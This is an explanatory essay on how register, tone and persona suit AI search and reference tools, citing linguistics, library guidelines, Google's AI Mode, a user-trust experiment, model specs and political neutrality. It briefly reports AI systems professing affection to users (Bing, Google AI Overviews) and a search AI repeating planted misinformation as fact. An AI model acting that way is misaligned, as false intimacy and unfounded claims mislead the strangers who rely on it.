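# Persona and tone for conversational AI in search and reference roles

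## What persona, tone and register mean in a search tool

A conversational AI system answers a typed or spoken question in sentences. Search engines, library websites and government help services now use such systems for work that a list of links, a catalog or a member of staff used to do. The systems run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of human writing. Their replies can differ in register (stiff or chatty), tone (kind or brusque) and persona (an anonymous service or a character with a name and a life story). These differences raise particular problems in reference tools, the systems that people consult for information, such as a search engine, an encyclopedia or a library desk.

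### Register, tone and persona

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation. The linguist Michael Halliday, in a 1964 book with Angus McIntosh and Peter Strevens, distinguished it from dialect. People use their own dialect more or less everywhere, but everyone has several registers and switches between them to suit the occasion. Halliday classified registers by three variables: *field*, what is going on, including the subject matter; *tenor*, the relation between the people taking part; and *mode*, the channel, chiefly speech or writing, and the role language plays in the event.

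When someone asks a search engine on their phone what a torn meniscus is, the field is medicine and the mode is text. The tenor is a layperson asking a better-informed stranger, so the answer has to explain that the meniscus is a pad of cartilage, which one surgeon would not need to explain to another. If the same person asks a smart speaker instead, only the mode changes, but the answer has to leave out the diagram, the links and any long sentence with a parenthesis.

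Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, treat the features of a register as functional, meaning that they tend to occur because they suit the situation (*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, 2025). Recipes, for example, use commands because a cook wants the next step. The term *style* is used separately, for the habits of one writer or period, such as Shakespeare's. In practice, style and register are hard to separate, since the patterns that identify an author also show up as small differences in register. Some of what users take for a chatbot's personality may therefore be just a register that its training has made habitual.

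Tone is the attitude a particular reply conveys, such as warm, curt, playful or hostile. Persona is the speaker a system presents itself as, through its name, manner, stated traits and claims about itself. If a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, "No, the capital is Canberra" and "Nope, it's Canberra" differ in register. "No, though plenty of people guess Sydney" and "No, as any atlas would have told you" differ in tone. "I'm Marco, your travel buddy, and I loved Canberra when I was there" adds a persona and a false claim, since the program has never visited Canberra.

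Tone is easy to confuse with tenor, which is the relationship between speaker and listener. A librarian has the same relationship with every visitor but can change tone from one visitor to the next.

In 1961 the American linguist Martin Joos described five styles of spoken English: frozen, formal, consultative, casual and intimate. Most reference questions belong in the consultative style, in which both parties take part and the speaker supplies background instead of assuming it, as a doctor does with a patient. The casual and intimate styles are for friends or family rather than for strangers using a search tool. Microsoft's Bing chatbot used the intimate style in February 2023 when it declared its love for a reporter.

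### The reference desk and the encyclopedia

People asked strangers for information long before computers, and two institutions developed manners for answering them. One is the library reference desk, where librarians use a short conversation called the reference interview to establish what the person wants to know. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), a division of the American Library Association, publishes professional guidance on these interviews. The current version is *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023).

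*RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024), which prints the English guidelines beside a Chinese translation, starts from the observation that users seldom finish with the question they first asked. They may begin with what they think a librarian can answer, or what they are comfortable telling a stranger. The librarian should therefore hear the person out, ask open and closed questions, restate the request, check that the restatement is right, and avoid jargon. During the search, the librarian should explain the choice of sources and search terms, and afterwards help the person judge whether the results are accurate, current or biased. Before closing, the librarian should confirm that the need has been met. If the question is outside the library's competence, the librarian should say so and refer the person to somebody better placed to answer it.

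Under the guidelines, the librarian "avoids expressing judgment, especially for controversial or sensitive topics," but is also welcoming and supportive, and may signal understanding with a nod or, online, an emoji. An earlier draft, RUSA's *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2022* (2022), called for a "receptive, cordial, and supportive manner" and for a tone of voice or written language that fits both the user and the transaction. The draft recommends friendliness because a person who asks a question shows some vulnerability, and the librarian is in the stronger position. RUSA's *Professional Competencies for Reference and User Services Librarians*, which its board approved in September 2025, also pairs collaboration with "remaining objective and non-judgmental." Reference librarians, then, treat friendliness toward the person and reticence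 about the topic as separate matters. A search assistant could have either without the other. What reticence requires of it is a question about neutrality.

The profession has cared about manner for a practical reason, which is that it affects how users judge the service. The committee behind the first guidelines, published in 1996, held that how a user sees a librarian's behavior strongly affects whether the user thinks the exchange succeeded. This claim is about perceived success, and a pleasant librarian can still give the user the wrong book.

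The other model is the encyclopedia. Its articles use the third person and the present tense, with no "I" and usually no "you," and every reader gets the same words. There is almost no tenor, because the writer does not know who is reading. This has considerable benefits, since the writer cannot flatter a particular reader or get drawn into a quarrel. But the writer also cannot ask what the reader meant, or notice that the reader is ten years old.

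Impersonal prose also affects how authoritative an answer sounds. *Imperative Interference* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects language models, describes the declarative register ("X is the case") as one that positions the speaker as a source of knowledge. Answers phrased this way sound authoritative even when they are wrong. A chatbot that imitates an encyclopedia adopts its authoritative tone but may not have editors to check what it says.

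### Ask Jeeves

Search engines had personas before they used language models. Garrett Gruener and David Warthen founded Ask Jeeves in Berkeley, California. The site launched in 1997 and invited people to type whole questions in everyday English, when most search engines were designed for keywords. Its mascot was Jeeves, the valet from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels. The character suggested to users that the site would act like a valet, who is discreet, knows more than his employer, and fetches things when asked.

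The Ask Jeeves persona consisted almost entirely of the name, the drawing and the invitation to ask. The material the service fetched came mostly from other people's web pages and kept their register, so the character was easy to remove. The company dropped Jeeves in 2006, brought him back for British users in 2009 as a computer-animated figure, and retired him there in 2016. Its owner ended a notice, *A Farewell to Ask.com* (2026), with the words "Jeeves' spirit endures" when the search business itself closed on May 1, 2026.

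### What sets a model's manner

A company that wants its search assistant to sound a certain way relies on a model to write the replies. Several layers shape the model's manner, and the company controls only some of them.

Training data and later fine-tuning largely determine a model's linguistic style, according to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models express obligation. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on web scrapes, digitized books and Wikipedia. Developers disclose little about the training data for later frontier models, but the mixtures they have documented are also mostly web pages and books. A model can absorb the norms of such writing, even in its choice of small words. *The Deontic Gap* raises the possibility that a model matches people in its use of "must" and "cannot" but underuses "have to" and "can't," which would make even its friendly replies sound slightly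 official.

After this first training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further to behave as an assistant, using example replies to imitate and rewards for the replies that human or automated raters prefer. Its style shifts toward what the raters favor, so if they favor enthusiasm, the model becomes enthusiastic even without a written instruction to be so. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) designed a way to measure such shifts. They generated machine counterparts to human-written texts in English and Czech, then applied the linguist Douglas Biber's method of counting linguistic features and finding which ones tend to occur together. They examined 16 frontier models and concentrated on the difference between base models (those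 with only the first training) and instruction-tuned ones. This comparison is useful for studying persona because a difference in manner between two versions of the same model points to the later training.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A search company can use it to name the assistant, ask for short answers or rule out certain subjects. The prompt has a register too, since its instructions can be written as commands ("Do X"), which invoke authority, or as statements of fact ("X is the case"). *Imperative Interference* reports that instructions with identical content had different effects in different languages, because the force of a command depends on the language. An operator who translates "Never use slang" for a dozen countries may find that the assistant follows it less strictly in some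 of them.

Unlike a plain chatbot, a search assistant runs a query, copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and generates an answer from them. Anyone could have written those pages. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) describes AI-generated DuckDuckGo search results that falsely reported President Trump's death from rabies, supposedly caught from Vice President Vance. Members of a Reddit forum that tries to feed misinformation to AI models had made a running joke of Vance dying of rabies. Dellinger blamed both the forum and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources. The forum supplied the content but not the way it was presented. A reader on the forum would have seen the joke among other jokes, but a reader of the search result saw it as the search engine's own report.

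The same episode shows that an operator may own little of the stack. DuckDuckGo's AI search tool and chatbot, Duck.ai, uses models from Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A company in that position has little say over the first two layers. It inherits assistant characters from several makers, and if it wants them to sound like one service, it has to rely mostly on the system prompt.

Last, the conversation so far affects tone. Each time the model replies, it processes the earlier exchange, including the user's wording and its own answers, so a conversation that has turned jokey tends to stay jokey.

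A search tool has a manner even if its operator leaves persona, tone and register unspecified. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured the formality of models' replies in different contexts using six features of language, including vocabulary with Latin roots, and also counted hedges ("perhaps," "seems") and discourse markers ("however," "therefore"). The writing changed with the context. Discourse markers were most common in the school and Reddit contexts, where the models produced structured argument, and hedges were most common in the neutral context. Even in the neutral context, the models' default register was formal, which the paper flags as a possible problem for children.

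### From links to written answers

For most of the web's history, all this would have applied to few searches. Google, the dominant search engine, changed that with two products. AI Overviews are written summaries above the list of links. AI Mode replaces the list with a conversation in which the user can ask follow-up questions. It opened in the United States in May 2025. Mohan (2026), writing for Google in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, reported that a year later it had passed a billion monthly active users worldwide and its queries had more than doubled every quarter. AI Overviews reach still more people, over 2.5 billion a month by Google's count, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

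These are the company's own figures, and the larger one reflects exposure more than preference. Overviews appear whether or not the user asks for them, and the PC Gamer writer who reported the number uses a browser extension to hide them. AI Mode is better evidence of a change in habits, because people write to it differently. Its average query is three times as long as a traditional search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage Numbers After One Year* (2026). A long question can include the asker's purpose, and sometimes their worry, which three keywords would leave out.

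The boundary between the two products has since faded. In June, *Google Experiments With Sending Chrome Searches Straight To AI* (Moon, 2026) reported a test in which searches from a trial version of Chrome opened in AI Mode by default. On Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. By September, it was becoming easier to move from search results into an AI conversation, according to *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users* (Chow, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT reached a similar combination from the opposite direction, starting as a chatbot in 2022 and adding web search later.

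A page of ten links has almost no voice. Its makers choose the order, but the titles and extracts are mostly other people's words. A written answer requires choices about whether to greet the user, whether to use "I," and whether to say "may" or "does," and "myocardial infarction" or "heart attack." If the question is a sad one, the answer can acknowledge that or go straight to the facts, and users will notice which. When Google's product was a list, its engineers could leave such choices to the publishers. Now the company has to make them itself or accept the defaults that come from the training data and the raters.

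## How a chatbot's register should vary with its deployment

The same model can write answers for a search page, a vet's help line and an app that plays a devoted friend. Few people would want it to sound the same in all three, but varying its register still needs justification, because some people would prefer one consistent character everywhere and others would let each user choose.

People infer from a tool's setting and manner what an answer is for and how far to rely on it. "Take two and lie down" reads as an instruction on a hospital's website but as a joke in a group chat. Numbered steps look like something to follow, while "hmm, I'd maybe try aspirin" looks like a friend's guess, even if the same model wrote both from the same source. Knowing that the writer is a program doesn't stop people from making these inferences. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar,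 Zhai and Fu, 2026) cites long-standing work arguing that people often apply social expectations to computers even when they know the machine isn't human.

A search tool serves all kinds of people, who usually want one piece of information and haven't chosen a relationship with the tool. Someone who types "chemotherapy how long" may be a patient, a nursing student or a novelist, and the operator often cannot tell which. A cheerful answer would suit the novelist but could hurt the patient. A plain answer will delight neither, but at worst it does little harm. Limiting the worst case matters much more for a tool that answers millions of strangers than for a chatbot that coaches one runner.

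The last premise is that a search tool that talks like a companion or coach suggests commitments it cannot keep. "I'm proud of you" implies that the speaker knows what you did last week and will take an interest next week. "I'm on your side" implies loyalty, which a reference tool should not offer because it serves people on both sides of a dispute, such as tenants and landlords. Companion apps may not keep such promises very well either, but their users signed up for the character, and their operators can at least build the memory and check-ins that character calls for.

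If this is right, a chatbot's register should depend on its deployment, and reference tools should be near the plain end of the range. Plain here means something like Joos's consultative style, not curtness. This applies only to defaults, so a search tool can still write a limerick about photosynthesis if a user asks for one.

The premise about what search tools are for is the most open to doubt. People already write longer queries in Google's AI Mode than in a search box, and someone whom a tool keeps talking for an hour has begun a relationship of sorts with it, whatever its makers intended.

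### One question in four deployments

Suppose someone writes, "my dog died, what do I do with the body?" The question is practical, sad and, in warm weather, rather urgent.

In a search box, a good answer might read: "Sorry about your dog. Wrap the body and keep it somewhere cool. A vet or pet crematorium can usually take it. Many places allow burial at home, but the rules differ, so check with your local authority. If a vet put the dog to sleep, ask the vet before burying it, because the drug can poison animals that dig up the body." Links to the local rules and to nearby crematoria would follow.

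The four-word condolence is worth including, even if a search page has no sorrow to express, because the user mentioned a death instead of typing "dog burial rules." A librarian who went straight to the bylaws would seem odd. Four words is about the limit, since a paragraph on grief would push the instructions down the screen, and the user did not ask for one.

The help line of a veterinary practice can go further because its operator can do more. The model can use "we" to refer to a real group of people. It can offer to have the body collected before six, ask how much the dog weighed in case the price of cremation depends on it, and use the dog's name if it is in the client's record. The tone can also be gentler, like a good receptionist's, because someone at the practice will answer the phone.

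A user who tells a general assistant such as ChatGPT that their dog has died may want a phone number or a conversation. The assistant can find out which with a short reply that offers a sentence of sympathy, gives the same steps, and asks where the user lives so that it can look up the rules. If the user then writes "she was fourteen," they are talking about the dog rather than what to do with the body, and the next reply should be about the dog too.

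On a companion app, the user picked the character and may have been telling it about the dog for months, so it makes sense to start with the loss ("Oh no, not Biscuit") and ask what happened. The character shouldn't claim to miss the feel of her ears. It still has to explain in the same reply what to do with Biscuit's body, which is lying on the kitchen floor and can't stay there long in July.

The greeting, length, order, pronouns and offers of further help all change with the deployment. Most of these changes follow from what the operator knows about the user and what it can do for them. An operator will probably choose a more suitable register by considering those two questions than by placing its product on a scale from cold to warm.

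The content should not change with the register. Every version should include the cool place, the vet or crematorium, the dependence on local law and the warning about the drug. The uncertainty should also stay the same, so an assistant that does not know the user's county should not sound surer about home burial because it has a confident persona. Operators can check whether a change of register has also changed the answer by looking for the drug warning, which is the detail a model is most likely to drop when it keeps things short on a search page or tries to be gentle in a companion app.

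### Looking a phrase up and saying it to someone

In June 2026, a Reddit user searched Google for "you mean a lot to me," probably expecting an explanation of the phrase. The AI Overview at the top of the page replied, "the feeling is mutual." Mehta repeated the search and got similar replies (*Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, 2026). For other affectionate phrases, some overviews returned the affection, some explained the phrase, and some suggested songs with matching titles. The ordinary results about meaning and usage appeared further down the page.

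Mehta then tried the same thing on general chatbots, which were less intimate than the search feature even though they are built for conversation. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all replied with thanks but no affection, in a tone more professional than friendly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro added that they were only AIs, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did not.

A person might type "You mean a lot to me" to say it to someone or to look it up, perhaps after receiving it in a text message and wondering how much to read into it. Philosophers call the first *using* an expression and the second *mentioning* it. Writers mark a mention with quotation marks, but few people bother with them in a search box, where a bare phrase is usually a lookup anyway. Someone who searches for "break a leg", for example, probably wants to know what it means. In a chat window, a bare phrase is usually addressed to the system.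 Both defaults are sensible in their own settings, but the AI Overview treated a search query as if it were a chat message.

One of the two possible mistakes is also worse than the other. A short note on what the phrase means would be a bit stiff for a lonely person who was talking to the search engine, but a declaration of affection is useless to someone who wanted the meaning. Lookup is therefore the safer guess on a search page, even when the operator is unsure. "The feeling is mutual" was a poor reply even to somebody who meant the words, because it professed affection for a stranger. The chatbots treated the phrase as addressed to them and replied politely without professing affection.

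The evidence is one Reddit post and one journalist's searches, which don't show how often this happened. Mehta thought generic phrases triggered it more than specific idioms did. A month earlier, AI Overviews had mishandled searches for words such as "ignore" and "remember," which suggests that the system was mistaking queries for messages, and that nobody at Google had chosen an affectionate persona. Google had acknowledged the earlier problem but had not fixed it by mid-June.

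### Three styles and three tasks

Even within one kind of product, planning a holiday may call for a different manner from checking a medical claim. Abukar and colleagues at the University of Glasgow tested this in an experiment published in August 2026. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 three system prompts. One made it extraverted (energetic, sociable and quick to propose the next step), another made it conscientious (structured, careful and focused on the task), and the third gave it little style, as a neutral baseline. Participants knew the assistants only as Titan, Europa and Neptune.

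Each participant planned a six-day trip to Turkey on £1,000, chose a phone costing between £600 and £800, and assessed the claims made for a three-day detox diet. They used each assistant once, and the order and the pairing of assistants with tasks varied. After each task, they rated how much they trusted the assistant and how willing they would be to delegate to it. The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

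| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Phone shopping | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Detox diet claims | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

No style was best overall. The best style depended on the task, and this interaction was statistically significant (F(2, 46) = 3.55, p = .037). If the pairing of task and style made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. The pairing accounted for about 13% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained (partial η² = .134). In a broader rating of the whole experience, each task had the same top-rated style as before, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051).

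The participants' comments help explain the pattern. People planning a trip liked follow-up questions because each one made the next step easier, but people who were shopping and wanted quick recommendations found them irritating. One shopper assigned the extraverted assistant wrote, "For a technical task, I expected more technical dialogue, less emotions." When the topic was the detox diet, people wanted research, links and ways to check the claims.

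These results support fitting manner to purpose, but they count against the view that a reference tool should simply have as little style as possible. The neutral assistant came last in two of the three tasks, including the detox task, the closest to reference work. In that task, the careful, orderly assistant beat it by the widest margin, and the extraverted one also scored higher. The careful assistant was also the briefest, averaging 90 words a reply, compared with 115 for the neutral one and 146 for the extraverted one. A plain reference tool therefore probably still needs to be visibly careful and organized.

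It is also unclear whether the trust was deserved, because Abukar and colleagues did not check the answers exhaustively for accuracy. They treated trust in the health task as a matter of user experience, separate from clinical correctness. If a chatbot gives a bad answer about detox diets, a manner that makes people trust it is worse than one that leaves them suspicious.

The sample was small and unusual. Twenty-eight people took part, 26 of whom provided complete data. Of these 26, 20 were aged 18 to 24 and 21 were men. Most were students, many in computing, and most already used AI assistants daily or weekly. Because each person did each task with only one assistant, every figure in the table averages the ratings of about nine people, and two participants who gave low ratings could change it noticeably. The researchers present the findings as plausible patterns, not as estimates for the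 population.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about search tools because it deliberately avoided exchanges that end after one answer, as many searches do. In pilot runs, the assistants' answers were so complete that the task could end after a single reply, so the researchers shortened the early replies to keep people talking.

### One character everywhere

A system that changes its manner from product to product may seem less honest than one with a steady character. We tend to distrust people who are cheerful with one customer and mournful with the next. It may also be less predictable. If users learn that an assistant writes "probably" only when there is real doubt, they can rely on that in every product, unless each operator adjusts the assistant for its own.

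Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts particular weight on character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models, compares Claude to a person who can "have good personal values while also being extremely good at their job."

That comparison supports varying the register more than it opposes it. A nurse with good values speaks differently to a frightened child, a colleague and a coroner, and nobody would call her two-faced unless she told the child's parents one dose and the coroner another. Honesty requires speakers to be consistent in what they assert, conceal and care about, which they can do while changing their vocabulary, length and warmth.

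Anthropic's rules for Claude leave room for its register to change with its deployment. Claude has to weigh the wishes of Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. The rules also allow Claude to play other personas, within limits. The AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes one of these limits in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, which is that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, "even while playing a non-Claude AI persona." A vet's help line could therefore call the assistant Rosie and have it talk like a receptionist, but Rosie could not claim to be human if a customer sincerely asked.

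The complaint about predictability is stronger. If ten products give the same model ten voices, people cannot learn to read a single voice. But people bring expectations to a setting, and most would find a library's search page *less* predictable if it talked like a running coach. Operators could also address much of the complaint by keeping the meaning of words that express certainty consistent. "Probably" should indicate about the same odds on a search page as in a companion app, even if the replies have little else in common.

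### Letting users choose, and OpenAI's retired style rules

Perhaps users should set a chatbot's manner themselves, since it may just be a matter of taste. At the end of the experiment, the Glasgow participants gave an average rating of 6.19 to choosing an assistant's style and 6.08 to having the system adapt automatically, both well above the midpoint of the scale. The more a participant's personality scores leaned toward extraversion and away from conscientiousness, the more that person tended to trust the extraverted assistant over the conscientious one (p = .019).

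Letting people choose a chatbot's style, for example from a menu of personalities, helps only those who reach the menu. Someone looking up a bus timetable on a borrowed phone will not, so the operator still needs a default. Adapting the style automatically is also difficult. Abukar and colleagues found that personality did not reliably predict how people behaved in the study's conversations, including how many turns they took, how many questions they asked or how much they wrote. An operator would therefore have little evidence for guessing a stranger's preferred style from a few queries.

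OpenAI has tried both a detailed default style and something closer to user choice. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful," and adaptable. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), gave far more detail in a chapter headed "Use appropriate style." By default, the model should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend." It should be warm and sometimes witty, without becoming saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak. It should also avoid unsolicited personal remarks, and one of the examples of bad behavior is a weather forecast that compliments the user's sense of style.

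Much of this chapter had the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone could override it. For example, a user who opened with "yooooooooo" would get a "Yo!" in return. OpenAI said it wrote defaults because working out the right manner from general principles each time, though possible in theory, would be impractical and would make a model's behavior harder for people to predict.

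The examples show that OpenAI mostly had a general assistant in mind. In one, a user writes that their father died last year and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply offers sympathy, suggests outlets such as a support group or a therapist, and ends by offering to listen. That suits a general assistant well but would be out of place above a list of search results. In another example, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret encryption key over an open network. The approved answer calls the method elegant and asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic. OpenAI marked a dry answer as a violation while acknowledging that it was good, and many people using a search page would prefer the dry answer.

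The 2025 text made some allowance for setting. It gave separate advice for voice conversations, and it encouraged clarifying and follow-up questions in live chat but ruled them out when another program would use the output. A summary on a search page falls somewhere between live chat and program input, since a person reads it but may not want to be asked anything.

OpenAI retired most of these rules on October 29, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the new Model Spec with the August 2026 version. The old style chapter, which included items on loving humanity, being warm, using Markdown formatting and keeping spoken replies brief, is no longer among the main headings. OpenAI explains in the new introduction that it deliberately left style, personality and many details of interaction open so that users' preferences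 can shape them.

That is also the stated reason for the change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, style is meant to adapt to what people prefer. The change fits a broader shift in what OpenAI expects of its models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model with that judgment should not need a specific rule against complimenting people in weather forecasts.

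Under OpenAI's rules, the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a side, but it should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports new sections on using context, such as past chats, and on following social norms. The section on norms may matter more for register than all the deletions, because register is largely a matter of social norms.

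The sharpest criticism concerns what OpenAI counted as style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that "loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," and would have given both that principle and "be curious" more authority instead of less. I think he is right about the category, since the old chapter put "Love humanity" and "Use Markdown" under one heading, although the first is a value and the second is a formatting rule. A new value, "Act with care," replaces some of the lost material, and under it the model should consider everyone its work affects. But a company has to distinguish manner from values to vary register safely, and the old chapter didn't do so clearly.

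The revision also leaves a gap for reference tools, because user preferences can fill it only where the operator knows them. ChatGPT may have months of past conversations to draw on, while a search page serving a signed-out user has only a few typed words. Predictability, OpenAI's earlier reason for writing defaults, still matters there, and a company that builds a search tool on OpenAI's models now has to define more of the default manner itself. How much will change in practice is uncertain. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that only use can show how closely they follow it.

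### When the products merge

Deployments are increasingly merging, but all of this assumes they are separate. Mehta describes Google as moving to eliminate the distinction between Search and its Gemini assistant. Someone can use the same box to look up a train, draft a eulogy and ask whether to leave their husband, so it is hard to say what register the product should have.

In such a product, the register has to follow the request. The argument for fitting register to deployment still holds, because the product mattered only as a guide to what people came for and what they would infer from the reply. It is a good guide when it does one job, but the wording of the request is a better one when it does twenty. "Dog burial rules Ohio" calls for the rules. "My dog died, what do I do with the body?" calls for the rules and a few words of sympathy. "My dog died and I can't stop crying" calls for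 a reply about the crying, even from a search engine. The Glasgow results suggest, tentatively, that a merged tool could also be livelier about holidays than about phones.

The request cannot fully replace the setting, however. Someone could type "You mean a lot to me" into a search box or a chat window, and only the setting shows whether it is more likely to be a lookup or a remark. An operator therefore needs the setting to interpret the request before choosing a manner that suits it. In a product that combines search and chat, the relevant setting is narrower than the brand. It includes whether the person typed into the browser's address bar or an ongoing conversation, and whether they pressed a button to start a chat. Google's test of opening Chrome searches in AI Mode by default weakens one of these cues, because it also puts people who only wanted to look something up into a conversation.

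When cues about register conflict or are missing, the operator needs a default. Apple has said that it prefers practical replies from Siri AI to companionable ones. That seems the better default for a tool people use to look things up, because it is easier to correct. Users who find an answer too dry can ask for a chattier one, but if they wanted only a definition, they have to scroll past any unwanted expressions of affection.

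## What neutrality asks of a search or reference tool

Neutrality means not advancing a side on contested questions. A search tool can use a plain tone and still take sides. "Rent control shrinks the supply of housing" is plainly worded, but many people at a public meeting about rents would object to it.

### Four kinds of neutrality

Suppose someone asks a search tool whether their city should bring in rent control, a legal cap on what landlords may charge.

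Neutrality of *wording* means using terms that neither side would take as an accusation. A reply that gives tenants and landlords equal space but keeps calling the policy a "rent grab" fails only on wording.

Neutrality of *stated opinion* means not saying which side is right. A reply can set out both cases fairly, in mild language, and still fail by ending with "so yes, your city should do it." This failure is at least easy to see, and a reader who disagrees can ignore the last sentence and use the rest.

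Neutrality of *selection and weight* concerns which sources, facts and arguments an answer includes and how much room it gives each. A reply about a housing policy might draw on four studies of developers who stopped building and none of tenants who kept their homes. Even if it were carefully worded and offered no verdict, it could still leave most readers opposed to the policy.

Neutrality of *self* means that the tool has no side and nothing to gain. If a letting agency runs the tool, readers have reason to double-check even a careful, honest answer. A chatbot that begins "As a renter myself" gives them the same reason by claiming a stake it doesn't have.

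Failures of selection are the hardest to notice because the reader would have to know what was missing. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example in which a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One reply that OpenAI marks as a violation describes a historic square in the heart of Beijing, the founding of the People's Republic there in 1949, and the parades since, but leaves out the massacre of 1989. The reply takes no position, and most of it is accurate.

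### The argument for neutrality

People who disagree about rents, abortion and God use the same few search tools. Hardly any of them chose a tool for its politics, and a search engine usually comes with the phone. A newspaper, by contrast, can campaign for a cause because its readers know its stance and can buy a different paper.

Readers also have trouble seeing what a written answer omits. A page of links shows rival headlines even to someone who opens only one, whereas a summary replaces them with a single account. The people who most need the summary know the least about the subject, so they are poorly equipped to notice what is missing. Accuracy alone does not protect them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) points out that an answer can deceive people without containing a falsehood.

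A model's leanings can do more harm than a librarian's because the model serves many more people. Librarians have leanings too, but each serves one town, and their leanings partly cancel out. A model that leans one way on rent control is likely to lean that way in every city where people ask about it.

A lean can also have unplanned effects. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The researchers asked the models to include their own "subjective thoughts" but did not instruct them to persuade anyone. Afterward, people of all political orientations were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A chat full of opinions is very different from a search answer, so the figure doesn't apply directly to search tools.

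Together these points support the fairly modest rule that a reference tool should not press a view on contested questions. A question counts as contested when informed people disagree about it because they weigh values differently or because the evidence is unsettled, not merely when it attracts a lot of angry posts.

The rule allows a tool to change people's opinions. Stray explains why by imagining a developer who repeats the voting study many times, adjusting the model after each round, until conversations with it no longer shift anyone's vote. That training would penalize every change of mind, including well-founded ones. The finished model might argue with people who were about to change their minds, hide information from them or even lie. A voter who looks up a candidate's record and finds a vote they dislike should be free to switch candidates, and a search tool that prevented this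 would be broken.

Some people would prefer a market of openly partisan tools, like the market in newspapers. Readers would then know roughly which way to correct for hidden omissions. This helps people who choose their tool deliberately, but not someone using whatever search box is on the library computer.

### Every summary leaves something out

The most common objection is that neutrality is impossible, so asking for it is pointless or even dishonest. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues the first half of this objection on both theoretical and practical grounds. In theory, every treatment of a political topic takes some position, and even silence can favor a side. Often there is also no neutral standpoint from which to judge an answer's neutrality. In practice, the training data and the people whose ratings shape a model introduce biases, often unintentionally. An eighty-word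 answer on rent control has to leave out nearly all of the research, and someone or something has to choose what stays.

All of this seems right, but it does not make neutrality a pointless goal, and the paper itself goes on to describe methods of approximating it. A tool can be made more neutral even if it can't be perfectly neutral. For example, the tool's makers could have made the reply that relied on four studies from one side more neutral.

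The point about standpoints is harder to answer. If two people disagree about which of two answers is more neutral, somebody has to decide. Stray proposes asking the people on each side. Under his definition, *maximum equal approval*, the best answer is approved by the same percentage of each side, and that percentage is as high as possible. People approve if they think the answer includes their view fairly, even if they dislike the rest of it.

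Suppose a company tests three drafts on rent control. The first gets approval from 85% of supporters and 40% of opponents, the second from 65% of each, and the third from 50% of each. Under Stray's rule, the company would choose the second. The first has slightly lower total approval and a large gap between the two sides, and the third is even-handed but satisfies fewer people than the second.

This replaces a philosophical dispute with a survey, which is a real advance but has some awkward consequences. Someone has to decide how many sides there are and who belongs to them. A side whose members reject every draft gains influence, because equal approval then depends on what they will tolerate. A company also can't run a survey for each of the billions of questions people type, so it would have to test a sample and hope that the model generalizes. Stray does not expect ideal results every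 time, and offers the rule as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

### Due weight

An even split misleads when people have more specific knowledge. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About half of the articles in the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Climate scientists were far from evenly divided, so by following a professional norm of fairness, the reporters gave readers a false picture of the science.

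Wikipedia addresses this problem with its rule of due weight, part of its neutral point of view policy. Articles should cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested a rough test: an editor can easily support a majority view from standard reference works, and can easily name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. A view that meets neither condition doesn't belong in a general article, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that it is flat.

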